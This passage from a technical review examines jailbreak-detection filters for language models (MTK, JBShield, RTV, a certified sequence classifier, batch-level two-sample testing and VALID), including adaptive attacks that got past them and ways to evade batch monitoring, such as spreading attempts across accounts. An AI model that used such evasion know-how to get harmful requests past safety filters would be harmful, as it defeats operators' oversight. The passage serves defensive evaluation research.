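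The last column of the table may also understate the attacker's success. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the share of attacks that got a harmful answer by the share that passed the filter, which is correct only if the two are unrelated. For MTK, 72% got a harmful answer and 24% passed, which gives 17%. If every attack that passed also got a harmful answer, the true figure would be 24%. In another setting the shares were 38% and 48%, which gives 18%, but the true figure could be anything up to 38%.

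Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might keep a prompt among benign neighbours in every layer while still getting a harmful answer. All their adaptive attacks appended an optimised string to the request. An attacker who reworded the whole request would have far more freedom.

MTK also detects far fewer attacks when false alarms must be rare, even if the attacks are fixed. On the fixed version of the appended-string attack, it caught 93% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of a million requests the 0.1% setting blocks 190 harmful ones and 999 benign ones, so about 16% of the blocks are correct.

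MTK's 2% false-alarm rate on borderline harmless prompts has the same weakness as T3's result on OR-Bench. The test prompts came from that benchmark, and so did a quarter of MTK's benign examples. The harmful prompts overlap in a similar way, because the researchers built their attacks from AdvBench requests and also stored AdvBench requests as harmful examples. When they varied the sources of the stored prompts, AUROC averaged 0.88.

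### Comparing several layers and token positions

A month before MTK, Derya and Sunar (2026) showed in *Revisiting JBShield* that a filter with a perfect reported score against adaptive attacks can still fail against a new one. JBShield measures two features of a prompt at chosen layers, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and blocks the prompt only when both are strong. Its developers had reported that no adaptive attack that appends a string to the prompt succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar designed a new attack of this kind, with full knowledge of the filter, and got harmful answers to 47 of 100 requests. Their attack suppressed one feature and left the other strong, which was enough because JBShield requires both.

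Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), uses the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average vector for harmful prompts and its average vector for harmless ones. Earlier research had linked movement along this direction to whether the model refuses. RTV measures the cosine between the refusal direction and the prompt's vectors at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from those numbers to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plainly harmful ones, and blocks the request if both distances are too large.

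RTV therefore doesn't block plainly harmful requests. It treats them as familiar, and in the tests their typical score was the same as that of harmless prompts. It relies on the model to refuse them, and looks for prompts that resemble neither plainly harmful requests nor harmless ones. But models often fail to refuse harmful requests that are reworded or disguised. If the numbers for such a request look like those of a plainly harmful one, RTV admits it and the model may answer.

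At a false-alarm rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to defeat JBShield, and at 1% it caught 81% of them. Those prompts were not adapted to RTV. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything about RTV, including its reference data and threshold, and had up to 600 optimisation steps per request. The best attack got a harmful answer past the filter for 7% of requests. It needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield, but the extra steps matter little to an attacker who needs only one working prompt.

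There is good reason to doubt the 7%. The formula printed for the attack rewards a prompt for being far from the harmless group, but the text describes the opposite aim. If the researchers ran the formula as printed, the part of the attack meant to evade RTV worked against the attacker. They tried five weights for this part in a pilot with 20 requests, and the smallest did best, which is consistent with that explanation. The formula may also just be a misprint.

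RTV's results on fixed attacks also suggest that the adaptive attack was too weak. RTV missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite requests in fluent language, and 28% of those from AutoDAN, which also produces readable text. Those figures count every prompt that passed the filter, whether or not the model then gave a harmful answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the 7%. Still, an attacker who knows the filter should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and could start with whichever existing method passes most often.

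Derya and Sunar attribute RTV's robustness to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. The prompt has to suppress the model's refusal while keeping the numbers of a harmless prompt so that it passes RTV. The conflict can't be absolute, because the model answers harmless prompts, which have those numbers. It may be hard to give a harmful request such numbers by appending a string, but fluent rewriting seems to do it fairly often.

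All the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The harmless prompts for fitting and testing both came from Alpaca, so the false-alarm rate for unfamiliar subjects or languages could be much higher than 5%.

### What this implies for T3 and the contrastive detectors

The tests of T3, KCD and MCD all used attacks fixed in advance, so their results don't estimate what an adapting attacker could achieve. The closest evidence, summarised by Derya and Sunar, comes from Bailey and colleagues, who bypassed several defences based on hidden layers. These included detectors that measure the Mahalanobis distance of a model's raw hidden vectors, much as MCD and the benign-only filters on LLaVA do. The attacks worked even though those vectors have thousands of dimensions, so measuring many numbers doesn't by itself protect a filter.

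The attackers in that work could alter the vectors that enter the model, whereas an ordinary user can only choose words. This difference is smaller for models that also accept images.

### Bounding how far a score can move

A proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, which more testing can't do. The argument from Lipschitz constants gave such a proof for images, provided the attacker stays within a budget. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) applies the same idea to a classifier that reads text one token at a time. The classifier is trained on labelled examples and doesn't measure similarity, but a similarity-based filter would face the same difficulty.

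The classifier keeps a state x, a short list of numbers, and updates it with the embedding u of each new token:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ.

Suppose an attacker may change every number in every token's embedding by up to δ. Let a be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix A, and b the same for B. If the attacker's earlier changes have moved the state by at most rₜ₋₁, then

rₜ ≤ a·rₜ₋₁ + δb.

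When a is below 1, the effect of old changes fades, and r never exceeds δb/(1 − a), however long the text is. When a is above 1, the bound keeps growing as the text gets longer. After 64 tokens, the bound is 62δb for a = 0.999 and about 2,900δb for a = 1.091. If the score can't cross the threshold, the classifier's decision is certified, meaning no change within the budget can alter it.

Thapliyal trained two small classifiers on 10,000 comments, one with a penalty that kept *a* just below 1 and one without it. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments whose decision was certified.

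| Largest change to each number (δ) | With penalty (a = 0.999) | Without penalty (a = 1.091) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.0005 | 37% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 13% | 0% |

The penalty clearly helps, but the budgets are tiny. A change of 0.0001 is smaller than the typical difference between a word's embedding and that of the same word with a letter missing. A budget of 0.001 covers only the closest pairs of synonyms. The certificates therefore can't cover a harmful request disguised with a cover story.

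The guarantee also applies only to these small comment classifiers. It doesn't cover Thapliyal's separate jailbreak detector, which has a related design. In the detector's first adaptive test, the attacker could make only small changes to the input vectors. The detector still caught all 20 harmful requests, and the average score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675. In the next two tests, the attacker could change the text itself. An attacker with access only to the detector's scores got 93% of 30 direct harmful requests past it, and one with full access got all 30 past it.

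The first attack had almost no chance of succeeding because its budget was too small to move any score near the threshold, so that test alone would have made the detector look perfectly robust. Neither of the later attacks got a harmful request past the detector when the request was wrapped in a role-play or similar template. Thapliyal attributes this to the harmful signal being spread over many tokens. The search stopped after ten steps, so it may also have been too short for those longer prompts. These figures count only prompts that passed the detector.

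### Testing batches of traffic

An attacker who adapts usually has to try many prompts before one works. A filter could use these repeated attempts by examining many requests together instead of judging each one separately. The limit from total variation distance would then apply to whole batches, and two distributions that overlap heavily for single requests can be easy to tell apart over many requests.

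*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a two-sample test for a model's hidden-layer vectors. The test checks whether a batch of incoming requests comes from the same distribution as a reference set free of attacks. T3's recall and coverage statistics also depend on other requests, but T3 uses them to score individual prompts, whereas this test scores the whole batch. It also identifies the features in which the batch differs from the reference set, which could help staff find the requests responsible.

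Attacks are hard to detect when they are diluted among benign requests. The table shows roughly how many requests a batch needs for the best possible test to detect 95% of batches with attacks while flagging 1% of benign batches. The figures are for the four kinds of request after the attackers have adapted, with a total variation distance of 0.20, and for a test that knows all the shares exactly.

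| Share of attacks in the batch | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50 |
| 10% | 3,600 |
| 1% | 340,000 |
| 0.1% | 34 million |

Detecting attacks that are ten times more diluted takes about a hundred times as many requests, because the shift in the average becomes ten times smaller while random variation in that average shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Over so many requests, ordinary changes in what people ask could easily hide the attacks or set off a false alarm.

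Grouping requests by account would avoid much of the dilution. If someone sends 50 disguised versions of a request from one account, the batch consists almost entirely of attacks, and the first row applies. The attacker could respond by using many accounts or mixing in harmless questions, or could search offline on a copy of the filter, which would leave no batch to detect.

On the llama3-jailbreaks collection, the proposed test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The jailbreaks fell into two groups, direct requests and requests wrapped in a template, and benign prompts divided the same way. This fits the earlier evidence that filters often react to a prompt's form. The word "adaptive" in the title refers to the test, which adjusts to the data it receives. Because the comparison used an existing collection of jailbreaks, it gives little evidence about attackers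 who know that someone is monitoring batches and spread out their attempts.

### Certifying that answers stay within a domain

The remaining defence, VALID, checks the answer in a way that the attacker's prompt can't directly influence. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces it for services with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions. VALID adds a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. Like a benign-only filter, it relies on permitted text alone, but it measures how probable an answer is instead of how close a request is to stored examples.

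The main model L first writes an answer y to the prompt x. The guide model G then computes G(y), the probability it would give that answer, without receiving the prompt. If y has N tokens, VALID accepts it when

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where the operator chooses k. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times, after which the system declines to answer. An answer off the subject tends to fail because the main model found it likely and the guide finds it very unlikely.

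The guarantee follows in two steps. VALID can accept y only if L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺG(y), so the chance of producing and accepting y on any one try is at most 2ᵏᴺG(y). With T tries, the chance that the system M gives this answer is at most T times as large:

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y), for every prompt x.

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the bound holds for any prompt, including one written by an attacker who knows both models and the value of k. Proving it doesn't require adaptive tests.

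Whether the bound is useful depends on the guide. Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 tokens, k is 5, and T is 1. If the guide gives each token an average probability of 2⁻⁷, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁴⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If the average is 2⁻⁴ instead, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions with Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They limited the probability of each answer in a set of off-topic answers to at most one in 100,000. At that limit, VALID wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers, and the system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. Tightening the limit to one in ten billion lowered the score to 47.7%.

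The guarantee covers only one exact answer at a time. An answer with 40 places where either of two words would do has 2⁴⁰ versions, about a trillion. If each has a bound of one in ten billion, the bounds add up to about 110. Since a probability can't exceed 1, that total puts no useful limit on the chance that the system gives one of them. The true chance may be low, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about one in a billion for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. That calculation works for a single wording but is too optimistic for a set of them.

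The researchers also checked the bound only on a finite collection of off-topic answers. They couldn't list every answer an operator would want to forbid, and the guide might assign a higher probability to an answer outside the collection.

The guide never receives the prompt, so it can accept an answer that fits the domain but not the question. In the researchers' example, a tax chatbot could correctly answer "once a year" when asked how often to file a return, but give the same answer when asked how often to shower.

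The guide also checks subject matter, not harm. Emde and colleagues say it probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot's guide might accept both a warning against a dangerous dose and a recommendation to take it. Restricting the subject therefore helps a mathematics tutor more than a chemistry tutor, as with benign-only filters.
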